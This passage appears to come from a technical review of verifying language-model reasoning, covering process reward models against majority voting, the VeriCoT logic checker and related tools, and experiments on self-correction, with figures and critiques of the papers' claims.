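The advantage over voting shrinks or disappears in some settings, however. The 7B PRM loses to voting when the generator is larger, and also when there are 64 samples. The loss at 64 samples comes from one small test of competition problems, where the PRM got four fewer right out of 40. The 72B PRM is 3.1 points ahead of voting with the small generator, but only 0.5 ahead with the large one. Voting on a 72B model's solutions (70.2%) also beats having a 72B PRM pick from a 7B model's solutions (69.3%), although generating the solutions takes more compute.

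The 72B ORM picks answers about as well as the 72B PRM. It is slightly behind in the first row and slightly ahead in the others, though its lead with 64 samples depends on four problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On ProcessBench, the ORM scores 38.9, half the PRM's score. This suggests that step supervision at this level greatly improves a model's ability to find errors but has almost no effect on how well it picks answers.

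### Better step checks from answer judgments alone

By September 2026, a much smaller verifier trained without step labels could find errors better than the 72B PRM. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* presents the training method, TIPS, which rewards the verifier only for its final verdict on a solution. The verifier also judges each step as right or wrong, but these judgments don't affect its reward.

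Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, still improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions with answer labels. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which were prompted without further training, but lower than o1-mini (87.9).

The improvement depends on the written thoughts, as the paper's theory predicts. Training raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with the thoughts, but by only 0.7 points when an ordinary version of the model gave labels without thinking first. Older ways of learning step scores from answer labels did far worse, scoring at most 45.3 even with 197,000 solutions.

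The effect isn't guaranteed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct soon gave better verdicts, but it became worse at finding errors after an early peak, probably because it had learned shortcuts to the verdict. A version of the model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces improved at both. Gains were also smaller on tool-use tasks, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points. A failed search for information, for instance, may contain no clearly wrong step.

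The paper tests answer picking with eight samples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of mathematics problems. TIPS first keeps the solutions whose answers it classifies as correct, then picks the one with the highest average step score.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 67.8% |
| PRM with sampled step labels | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | 73.3% |
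| Ceiling | 78.1% |

TIPS achieves more than half of the possible gain over voting, but nearly all of that gain was present before training. Training raised the ProcessBench score by 25 points but improved answer selection by only half a point. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a newer reasoning model and is probably better at these problems than the model whose solutions it judges. Some of its success may come from solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which would make it partly an answer verifier.

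### Scoring solutions that recover from mistakes

Reasoning models often correct themselves, and a product or minimum of step scores can't reflect that, because one low score condemns the whole trace. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, designed a PRM that allows for recovery. After each step, the solution is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For step $t$, the PRM estimates a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes a spoiled one. The probability that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

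$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose a model adds two numbers wrongly, and the PRM assigns a break probability of 0.9 to that step. The solution is now valid with probability 0.1. If the next step redoes the sum, with a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new error, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The probability after the last step is the score of the whole solution.

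This also gives a natural way to learn from both kinds of label. Step labels train the intermediate values, and an answer label trains the final value, which depends on every earlier break and repair. The team used a fifth of the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

They tested it on MATH problems with six generators and between 8 and 128 samples. A single sample is right 64.4% of the time on average. Picking with a PRM trained only on step labels raises this to 69.1%. A PRM trained only on answer labels gets 73.9%, the 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues 74.1%, and the new method 74.4%. The comparison doesn't include majority voting, which needs no PRM, so it isn't clear whether any of these methods beats it.

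The most striking result is for the one generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The PRM trained only on step labels picked a right answer 46.0% of the time, worse than taking a single sample (51.6%), while the new method reached 63.3%. One possible explanation is that the human labels stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them gets no examples of solutions that recover from an error. But 51.6% is suspiciously low for this generator, since the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gets 65.8% in the same test. A length limit may have cut off many of its answers, in which case a verifier could gain a lot just by picking finished solutions.

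Repair itself contributes little to picking answers. Without it, the average falls from 74.4% to 73.6%. Training the same PRM on answer labels alone, without step labels, lowers the average even less, to 74.2%, but it lowers the ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2. Zhang and colleagues saw the same split between picking answers and finding errors with their ORM.

Step scores can also guide the model while it is still writing a solution. In beam search, the model extends each of a few partial solutions in several ways and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Earlier results were discouraging. Uesato and colleagues found that picking after every step gave an error rate one or two points higher than picking among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues got 66.6% when their 72B PRM chose each next step from eight candidates, and 66.5% when an ORM picked from eight finished solutions.

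Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B keep four partial solutions and try twelve continuations of each. Their method reached 79.8% on the MATH problems, compared with 74.9% for the PRM with only answer labels. With only step labels, the search reached 61.4%, below the generator's 65.8% in one attempt with no verifier. A verifier's mistakes do more harm during search than when picking among finished answers, because the search cannot recover a good partial solution once the verifier discards it.

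## A logic-based checker tested as predictor, feedback and data filter

VeriCoT translates each reasoning step into logic and uses a solver to test it. It is meant for law, biomedicine and other reasoning from documents, whereas the selection experiments are nearly all about mathematics and most of their verifiers are trained models. Feng and colleagues released VeriCoT in November 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They tested the same checker as a predictor of right answers, as feedback for revision and as a filter for training data, so its value in each role can be compared.

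### How the solver checks four sentences about Charlie

Under the rules in a benefits document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify in 2023? The trace has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. Any child aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies.
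4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT keeps a list of established facts, which is empty at the start. For each step, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) writes a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and relations, and words like "every" and "some". Step 2 becomes

$$\text{age}(\text{charlie}, 2023) \le 18.$$

The model reuses the vocabulary of earlier formulas where it can. After step 1 the vocabulary includes birth years but not ages, so the model has to declare a new function for a person's age in a given year and try again. If it still can't express the step after three such rounds, it stops.

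Z3, an automatic solver for logic and arithmetic, then runs two tests. In the contradiction test, it looks for a situation in which the established facts and the new formula are all true. If there is none, the step contradicts the facts. In the entailment test, it looks for a situation in which the facts are true and the new formula is false. If there is none, the step follows from the facts. Step 2 doesn't contradict the facts, but it doesn't follow from them yet, because none of them connects birth years to ages. They still allow Charlie to be 40, for example.

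The model then supplies the common-sense premise that links them:

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{age}(x,y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x).$$

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, step 2 now follows, and VeriCoT adds both the premise and the step to the established facts. Step 1 also needs a premise, which the model copies from the question. For step 3, the model finds the document's rule, which covers everyone under 21 and therefore everyone aged 18 or under. Step 4 follows from the established facts.

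Z3 cannot check whether a premise is true. If the model supplied the premise "the sky is purple", Z3 would reason from it. VeriCoT therefore has an optional step in which a language model checks whether each premise attributed to the document is actually there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

A step that fails gets one of three labels:

- *Contradiction*: the established facts rule the step out.
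- *Ungrounded*: the step doesn't follow, even with the premises the model found.
- *Untranslatable*: the model couldn't write the step as a formula.

The labels are less exact than they seem. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But the premise only sets an upper limit on his age. If Charlie were 14, both the premise and the false step would hold, so Z3 would find no contradiction and the correct label would be "ungrounded". The step fails either way, but the model would get different feedback for its revision.

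### How well a pass predicts a right answer

Feng and colleagues call VeriCoT a strong predictor of whether the final answer is right. They tested it on ProofWriter (logic questions about small sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law, from the LegalBench collection). The last column below is calculated from their results and does not appear in their paper.

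| Test set | Base accuracy | Pass rate | Precision | Rejected traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (400 questions) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (340 questions) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (367 questions) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, for example, 42.5% of all traces pass VeriCoT's check and have a right answer. VeriCoT rejects 54.8% of traces, and 61% of those have a right answer (33.3% of all traces).

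The claim holds on ProofWriter. Traces that pass VeriCoT reach the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 61% for traces that fail. VeriCoT passes 56% of traces with right answers and 11% of those with wrong ones, so by the earlier precision formula, a pass multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 5.

On BioASQ, the checker accepted 26% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.2. Of the roughly 86 traces it accepted, about 72 had right answers, and a random pick of 86 would have had about 70. On the tax questions, a pass multiplied the odds by 1.7, but the roughly 56 accepted traces included only about four more right answers than a random pick would have. With samples this small, neither result is clearly different from chance.

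The pattern is the same when a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the questions. Precision is 76.7% on ProofWriter, against a base accuracy of 47.5%, and 83.1% on BioASQ, against 77.4%. The gap on ProofWriter is larger than with the stronger model (29 points instead of 18), even though a pass multiplies the odds by a smaller factor, about 3.6. The formula predicts this effect of base accuracy.

ProofWriter suits a logic checker unusually well. Its sentences are short and literal, the text contains all the premises, and the answer follows by deduction alone. In biomedicine and law, the model has to decide what a passage implies and which background facts to assume, and a solver can't check either decision.

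#### What premise generation adds

Without premise generation, VeriCoT accepts only 3.3% of traces on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% (two traces) on the tax questions. People and models leave out most of the premises they rely on, so a checker that can't fill them in is of little use.

It also means that a pass depends heavily on premises that the model wrote itself. The judging model rated 87–96% of the document premises as grounded and 84–93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable, with the 84% coming from the tax questions. These ratings come from a language model, and Feng and colleagues don't compare them with human ratings.

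Two other logic checkers have higher precision than VeriCoT on the tax questions, at 92.0% and 94.1%. But they accept only about 25 and 18 traces, so one more wrong answer among them would lower either figure by about four to six points.

### Three rejected traces

Feng and colleagues give a worked example of each kind of failure. The traces in all three examples reach the right answer, as rejected traces typically do on all three test sets.

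The ProofWriter trace is about whether a mouse visits a rabbit. It derives the right answer from the rules, but it includes the false claim that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of eating in the text. A rabbit also eats a dog. VeriCoT correctly rejects this step, although the answer doesn't depend on it. It labels the step "ungrounded", even though the step contradicts the text, because it tests for contradictions before it looks for new premises, and the rabbit eating the dog wasn't yet among the established facts.

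In the tax trace, a model decides that a section about agricultural labour applies to a farm worker called Bob. The trace fails because VeriCoT can't translate the remark that there "might be" jurisdictional implications, since the remark expresses a possibility. The model then deletes the remark, and the trace passes. The argument is no better than before, and a reader might have wanted to know about the jurisdictional issue.

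The BioASQ trace is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The established facts include that these pores only let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and that large therapeutic molecules weigh more. Z3 finds a contradiction between these facts and the trace's conclusion that the pores let large therapeutic molecules through.

The revised trace passes the check without resolving the conflict between the model's sources. It keeps the 1,000-dalton limit but also relies on the premises that a pore called Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel, that Cx43 lets large molecules through, and that large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Given that Cx43 pores exist, these can all be true only if no large molecules exist. Z3 allows that possibility because the revised trace never states that a large molecule exists.

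### Revision produces more passes, but not more right answers

When a trace fails, Feng and colleagues send the model its steps, the formulas, the premises and the errors, and ask for a new version. The results below are for the basic variant, which doesn't use the premise judge:

| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
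| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Pass rates rise by 8 to 15 points. The number of correct answers falls by about seven on ProofWriter and rises by two on BioASQ and five on the tax questions, a net change of roughly zero over 1,107 questions. Adding the premise judge doesn't improve accuracy, which is 73.7%, 80.5% and 81.0% on the three datasets.

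Feng and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the share of all questions whose answer is both verified and right. With the premise judge, this share rises by 41% in relative terms, averaged over the three test sets. But a model can raise it without getting more questions right, by rewriting traces that already had right answers until they pass. In the basic variant, the share on ProofWriter rises by nearly 12 points while accuracy falls.

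The base rates make this result unsurprising. On BioASQ, VeriCoT sends back about 204 traces with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, so the model has about four times as many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one as to fix a wrong one. Accuracy still holds up, which suggests that the model mostly keeps its answer and rewrites the argument.

That may be useful to someone who needs a checkable argument, but passing after revision can be weaker evidence of a right answer than passing the first time. About 78% of the ProofWriter traces that pass only after revision have right answers, compared with 94% of those that passed at once. The number of wrong answers that VeriCoT accepts more than doubles, from about 11 to 24. The drop isn't clear in the other two sets, but their numbers are too small to rule it out.

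It is also unclear how much the logical feedback contributes, because the trial did not compare it with simply asking the model to try again. Feedback from a simpler checker, which translates steps directly with little premise generation, raised accuracy by 3.1 points on BioASQ and 2.5 on the tax questions. These gains were larger than VeriCoT's, but they started from lower accuracy.

### Training on traces that pass

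For the filtering experiment, Feng and colleagues collected about 1,200 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on randomly chosen traces and another on traces that passed both the solver and the premise judge.

They then continued with preference training on about 900 pairs of traces, using direct preference optimization. Each pair has one trace that passed and one that failed on the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write the one that passed than the one that failed. The conference version of the paper adds two reinforcement learning runs, one rewarding right answers and one rewarding both right answers and VeriCoT passes.

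| Training | BioASQ pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random traces | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Passing traces | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Passing traces, then preferences | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |
| Reward for right answers | 25.6% | 76.2% | 27.8% | 58.5% |
| Reward for right answers and passes | 27.4% | 77.6% | 30.2% | 59.5% |

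Training on traces that passed the checker gave higher scores than training on random traces, by 1.2 points on BioASQ (about 4 questions) and 3.8 points on ProofWriter (about 15 questions). An improvement is plausible, but with one run per condition these gains could be noise.

The ProofWriter accuracies are also very low. Every statement in the test set is either true or false, so guessing between the two would get about half right if they are evenly split. The model can score below that because it can also answer "unknown", which is never correct here. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "unknown" less often.

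Surprisingly, training on passing traces doesn't make the model's own traces pass more often than training on random ones. The pass rate is the same on BioASQ and slightly lower on ProofWriter. So filtering doesn't seem to have made the model's arguments more verifiable.

Feng and colleagues' simpler explanation is that the filtered data contains more right answers. If the training questions resemble the test questions, about 94% of the filtered ProofWriter traces have right answers, compared with 76% of the random ones. On BioASQ the figures are 84% and 81%. The larger difference on ProofWriter would explain why filtering helps more there.

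But if this is why it works, keeping only the traces with right answers should work at least as well. Both datasets come with answer keys, so the team could have done this with almost no effort, but none of the fine-tuning runs does. The experiment is therefore evidence that a logic check can partly replace a missing answer key, which is how Feng and colleagues recommend using it, but not that checking the steps works better than checking the answer. Other filtering trials compare the two directly.

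Preference training has the same effect as revision. The pass rate rises by about four points on both datasets, while the number of correct answers falls by one on BioASQ and rises by three on ProofWriter.

The reinforcement learning runs are the only ones that use the known answers. On ProofWriter, rewarding right answers gives 58.5%, far above any result from filtering, and adding a reward for passing gives 59.5%. On BioASQ, the two runs reach 76.2% and 77.6%, below the fine-tuned models. The results table marks these runs "only 4 steps", so they are at best preliminary. In the BioASQ run that rewards passing, precision is 77.3% and accuracy is 77.6%, so answers that pass are no longer more likely to be right than answers overall. With about 93 accepted traces, this could also be chance.

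### When the translation is the problem

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the main limits. The language model can mistranslate a step or supply a premise with no good basis. A pass proves that the formulas follow from the premises, but the original sentences may not follow, and the premises may be false.

The VeriCoT experiments can't measure how often this goes wrong, because they compare VeriCoT's verdicts with answers, not labelled steps. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) provides such labels for other logic checkers. Its dataset contains 5,194 steps in 1,409 traces. Some traces are correct proofs that the researchers damaged by negating a sentence, removing a premise or inserting an irrelevant one. Mixtral and Llama models wrote the rest. The researchers labelled each step in the model-written traces themselves, and their labels agreed 98.6%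 of the time.

In this dataset, a step is valid if its conclusion follows from its stated premises, and grounded if each premise comes from the text or an earlier conclusion. The grounding rule is stricter than that of VeriCoT, which lets a model add common-sense premises.

The most realistic part is based on FOLIO, a set of logic questions with varied wording. Of the steps that Llama 3 wrote for it, 67% are valid. The table compares ways of deciding which ones:

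| Method | Accepted steps that are valid | Valid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every step if the final answer is right | 72% | 69% |
| Ask a small Llama 3 model whether the step follows | 74% | 89% |
| VANESSA with the small Llama 3 model | 81% | 64% |
| LINC (model translates, prover checks) | 87% | 55% |
| VANESSA, fully symbolic | 97% | 26% |

A right answer is weak evidence that any individual step is valid. Knowing that the answer is right raises the chance that a step is valid from 67% to 72%, and for steps by the other two models on FOLIO, the increases are 2 and 8 percentage points.

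LINC is the method most like VeriCoT, because both use a language model to translate each step and a theorem prover to test it. The steps LINC accepts are more often valid than those the small model accepts when it judges them directly, but LINC rejects nearly half of the valid steps. The traces average about three steps. If LINC accepts each valid step with probability 0.55, independently of the others, it accepts only 17% of fully valid three-step traces. VeriCoT's pass rates could be low for a similar reason, with rejections of valid steps adding up over a trace.

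Many of these rejections come from translation, because every step on which LINC failed to run counted as a rejection. LINC failed on 0–5% of the steps in ProofWriter, 24–30% of those in FOLIO and about 45% of those in EntailmentBank, which has more varied phrasing. The lower failure rate on ProofWriter supports the view that it is an easy case for logic checkers.

VANESSA, the researchers' own checker, is designed to avoid full translation. It uses fixed grammar rules to split sentences at words like "and" and "if", and leaves the pieces in English. For example, "Alex plays football and eats pasta" becomes two statements joined by a logical "and". A small language model then judges only whether one simple statement implies another, such as whether being a fan of bread means liking bread. The fully symbolic version requires the statements to match word for word, so the steps it accepts are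 almost always valid, but it misses most valid steps.

A language model can get even a task that small wrong. VANESSA accepted the argument that Djokovic is a professional tennis player because all professional tennis players are athletes and Djokovic is an athlete. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The language model had judged that being an athlete implies being a tennis player, probably because it had learned who Djokovic is. VeriCoT can have the same problem, since a model that has learned that the conclusion is true can supply it as common sense.

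Classical logic also accepts some arguments that people wouldn't. If the Earth revolves around the Sun, then "if all pigs can fly, the Earth revolves around the Sun" is formally true, and anything follows from contradictory premises. VANESSA uses modified rules that block both kinds of argument. With a conventional solver instead, the share of accepted FOLIO steps that are valid falls from 81% to 69%, barely better than accepting everything. VeriCoT uses a conventional solver but tests each new premise for consistency with the established facts, which should prevent the second and worse problem.

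#### Whether to trust the translator

Sadeddine and Suchanek (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, make the general objection that anyone who doesn't trust a language model to reason has no reason to trust it to translate into logic. That goes too far, because translating one sentence is a different task from a ten-step deduction, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. LINC's results on FOLIO are a counterexample, since the conclusions accepted by translation plus a prover are more reliable than those accepted by a model of the same size when asked directly.

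The objection also weakens as models improve. LINC's translator in these tests was an 8-billion-parameter model, and VeriCoT's is two years old. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write logic programs, run them in Z3 and repair them after seeing the output. Across 37 benchmarks, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. These models solve problems rather than check existing traces, and Ganguly and colleagues warn that a program that runs successfully may still misrepresent the question. But a newer translator would probably let VeriCoT accept many more sound traces. It would help less on BioASQ, where the problems are largely with premises.

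Another approach looks for translation errors directly. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model translate each step twice, once as written and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions disagree about what the step claims, or the apparent error disappears after a harmless rewording of the formula, the system attributes the error to the translation rather than the reasoning. This could have helped with a case like the tax trace. It can't catch a mistake that appears in both translations, which is likely when a sentence is misleading. A trace also passes if either version holds up, which should reduce false alarms but let through more flawed traces.

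Cui and colleagues report that their system detects flawed reasoning better than other methods and gives better feedback. However, they label every trace with a wrong answer as unfaithful, so a checker can do well on part of the test just by detecting wrong answers.

A model can also write its steps in a form that needs no translation. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku solve grid puzzles by making one claim at a time in a fixed format, for example that Alice's pet is the cat. A program rejects claims that contradict earlier ones and fills in whatever follows from the accepted ones. The model solved none of the 14 puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought, 12 with this method, and all 14 when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next.

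The perfect score came mainly from the suggestions. In a separate comparison, the suggestions alone gave 100% and the check alone 72%. With the suggestions to guide it, the model's deductions were mostly right. The program is also more lenient than VeriCoT's solver, because it only tests for contradictions, so a made-up claim passes if it is consistent with what came before.

### Whether the model used the facts it cites

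A trace can be sound without reflecting how the model reached its answer. VeriCoT checks only the text, so it can't show whether deleting the under-21 rule from the document would change what the model writes about Charlie.

*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) also turns the document's facts and the steps of the trace into logical statements, and checks them with a solver and a language model. It also estimates which facts the model relied on for each step, by testing how the step depends on them. It gives each step three scores: whether the whole document supports it, whether the facts the model relied on support it, and whether it helps to reach the answer. Neither VeriCoT nor the annotated deduction dataset covers which facts the model relied on or whether a step helps to reach the answer.

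Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT outperforms several other ways of measuring faithfulness on three sets of questions about given facts. This comparison tests whether the trace matches the model's actual basis for its answer, so it doesn't establish how often traces with good scores end in right answers. A model can rely on exactly the facts it cites and be wrong because those facts are wrong, or ignore them and be right because it remembered the answer.

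## Trials of self-correction guided by a check

When Feng and colleagues sent traces that had failed VeriCoT's check back for revision, many more traces passed, but the number of right answers hardly changed. Revision can even lower accuracy, because the model may change a right answer to a wrong one.

### When revision pays

The effect of revision depends on the base accuracy $a$ and four rates:

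- *Detection rate* ($d$): the share of wrong answers that the check flags.
- *Repair rate* ($r$): the share of flagged wrong answers that the model then gets right.
- *False-alarm rate* ($q$): the share of right answers that the check flags.
- *Damage rate* ($b$): the share of flagged right answers that the model then gets wrong.

The change in accuracy is the gain from repairs minus the loss from damage:

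$$\Delta = (1-a)\,d\,r - a\,q\,b.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. The check flags 120 (60%) of the 200 wrong answers, and the model corrects 48 (40%) of them, which raises accuracy by 4.8 points. The check also flags 120 (15%) of the 800 right answers, and the model makes 60 (50%) of them wrong, which lowers accuracy by 6.0 points. Overall, accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

This check flags wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones, but there are four times as many right answers, so it flags equal numbers of each. With the same four rates, revision would raise accuracy by 5.1 points for a model that is right 60% of the time and lower it by 5.9 points for one that is right 95% of the time. It would leave accuracy unchanged for a model that is right 76% of the time.

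A check that always judges the answer correctly catches every wrong answer and never flags a right one, so revising only the flagged answers can't lower accuracy. Knowing which step is wrong should mainly raise the share of detected errors that the model fixes. Even when revision improves accuracy, using the same compute to sample more answers and take a vote might improve it more.

### Revision with no outside information

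Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. Nothing but the model's own review guided the second attempt. The table shows the share of right answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model and problems | First answer | After one revision | After two |
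|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

In one example, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags are $2 each. GPT-3.5 first multiplies by 0.75 twice and gets $18, then corrects the answer to $24. In another example, it calculates the cost of a month of yogurt correctly, then writes that it has found a mistake and changes the answer to a wrong one. On GSM8K, it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

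Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the prompt. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. With more neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% on GSM8K, a difference of one to three questions out of 200. Llama-2's accuracy still fell steeply with neutral wording. So the evidence that revision didn't help these models is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the better ones.

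Some apparent gains in earlier work also came from unclear initial prompts. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instructions didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, and revision raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 82% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered the share to 75%.

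They also compared revision by debate with voting. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's GSM8K solutions for two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and answered 83.0% of the problems correctly. A majority vote among nine independent responses was correct on 88.2%.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself by rewarding it over two attempts at the same problem. If the model is rewarded only for right answers, it can learn to give its best answer first and never change it. SCoRe therefore starts by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and later adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Before training, revising lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%.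 After training, revising raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The improvement in the first attempt (7.4 points) was larger than what revision added (4.4 points).

Newer models sometimes improve without any such training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on all 18 tasks it lists from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Averaged over models, the gains range from 1.0% on resolving ambiguous pronouns to 16.2% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. Revision helps more on hard tasks because fewer first answers are right, so there are fewer it can make wrong. But these gains are measured against the first answer, which is easier to beat than a vote among several answers.

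*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared revision and voting at equal compute, mostly with open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In its method, a model revises a solution until a revision repeats the previous version word for word. The model then uses the remaining compute to sample new solutions and revise them in the same way, and a vote decides the final answer. With the most compute tested, this method matched plain majority voting on three of five sets of mathematics problems and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two.

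Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, and 49% of first revisions changed nothing. Plain voting got about six times as many votes from the same compute. The one clear advantage of revising was speed. On part of MATH, the new method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one GPU, while voting took 176.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy.

The trial also directly supports the gain-and-loss calculation. Bilal and colleagues measured *net repair*, the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, as a share of all revisions. It correlated at 0.76 with the method's advantage over voting. Where net repair was negative, voting beat the method by 8.7 points on average. This pattern was strongest on LiveBench's logic puzzles, which include zebra puzzles, the task with the largest gains on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Whether a model can usefully revise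 its work therefore seems to depend at least as much on the model and the baseline as on the type of problem.

### Revision after a verdict

Before Huang and colleagues, researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same problem sets. They had used the answer key to stop once the answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this rule, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without the key it lowered accuracy to 41.8%.

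Even that gain is weak evidence of reasoning. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two attempts, bringing accuracy to about 88%. This objection doesn't apply when answers can actually be checked, for example by running a program against unit tests.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, deliberately used an answer key to separate repairing an error from noticing one. The model writes its solution in numbered steps. If the answer is wrong, the model is told only that it is wrong. It then has to pick the step where it thinks the reasoning first went wrong and resume from just before that step. It can do this up to ten times.

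One problem is to find the distance between two parallel lines. Qwen2.5-32B makes its first mistake in step 3, where it projects a connecting vector onto the wrong direction. When the answer turns out to be wrong, it marks step 4 as the error, keeps the faulty step 3 and gets another wrong answer. It then marks step 3 as the error, switches to a different formula and gets 7, which is right.

Revision guided by an answer key raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points across eight models. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy across all 540 problems rose from 65% to 83%, compared with 70% for a vote among ten samples. This comparison is biased towards revision, because voting had no answer key and the team didn't equalize compute. Three of the six problem sets are also multiple choice, so telling the model its answer is wrong rules out an option.

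Samanta and colleagues found that a new attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often when the model went back far enough to remove the first error, as judged by three Claude models. Some of that difference may be due to problem difficulty, since a model is probably better at both finding and fixing mistakes on easier problems. Still, the parallel lines example shows how a false step left in place can spoil the next attempt.

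#### When the model supplies the verdict

Most of the gain disappeared when the models judged their own answers without the key. Revision corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, revision lowers the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 73% of the time before revising. The checks also became less reliable with each round, because the models rejected more and more of the right answers still under review.

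A version that passes the model's written criticism on to the next attempt did much better with the GPT-OSS models. GPT-OSS-120B gained 22.2 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 15.9, while no Llama or Qwen model gained more than 3.9. But the team had left GPT-OSS's thinking phase empty so that all of its reasoning would be visible. The larger model's first solutions averaged only about 530 tokens, whereas its checks used about 10,200 per problem. On AIME problems, the larger model's score rose from 28% to 83%, well above the 59% it reached with the answer key but without the written criticism. The most likely explanation is that the model did not work through the problem properly until it checked its solution. Such checking is useful, but an ordinary first attempt with thinking switched on might have done as well.

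The choice of checker matters. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only the checker and kept the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule the same. Models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, and this leniency made self-checking a net loss. A lenient check does little damage but finds few errors to repair.

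### Revision after learning which step is wrong

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) split self-correction into finding the mistake and fixing it. They collected 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake in each. In one trace, the model has to sort four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step.

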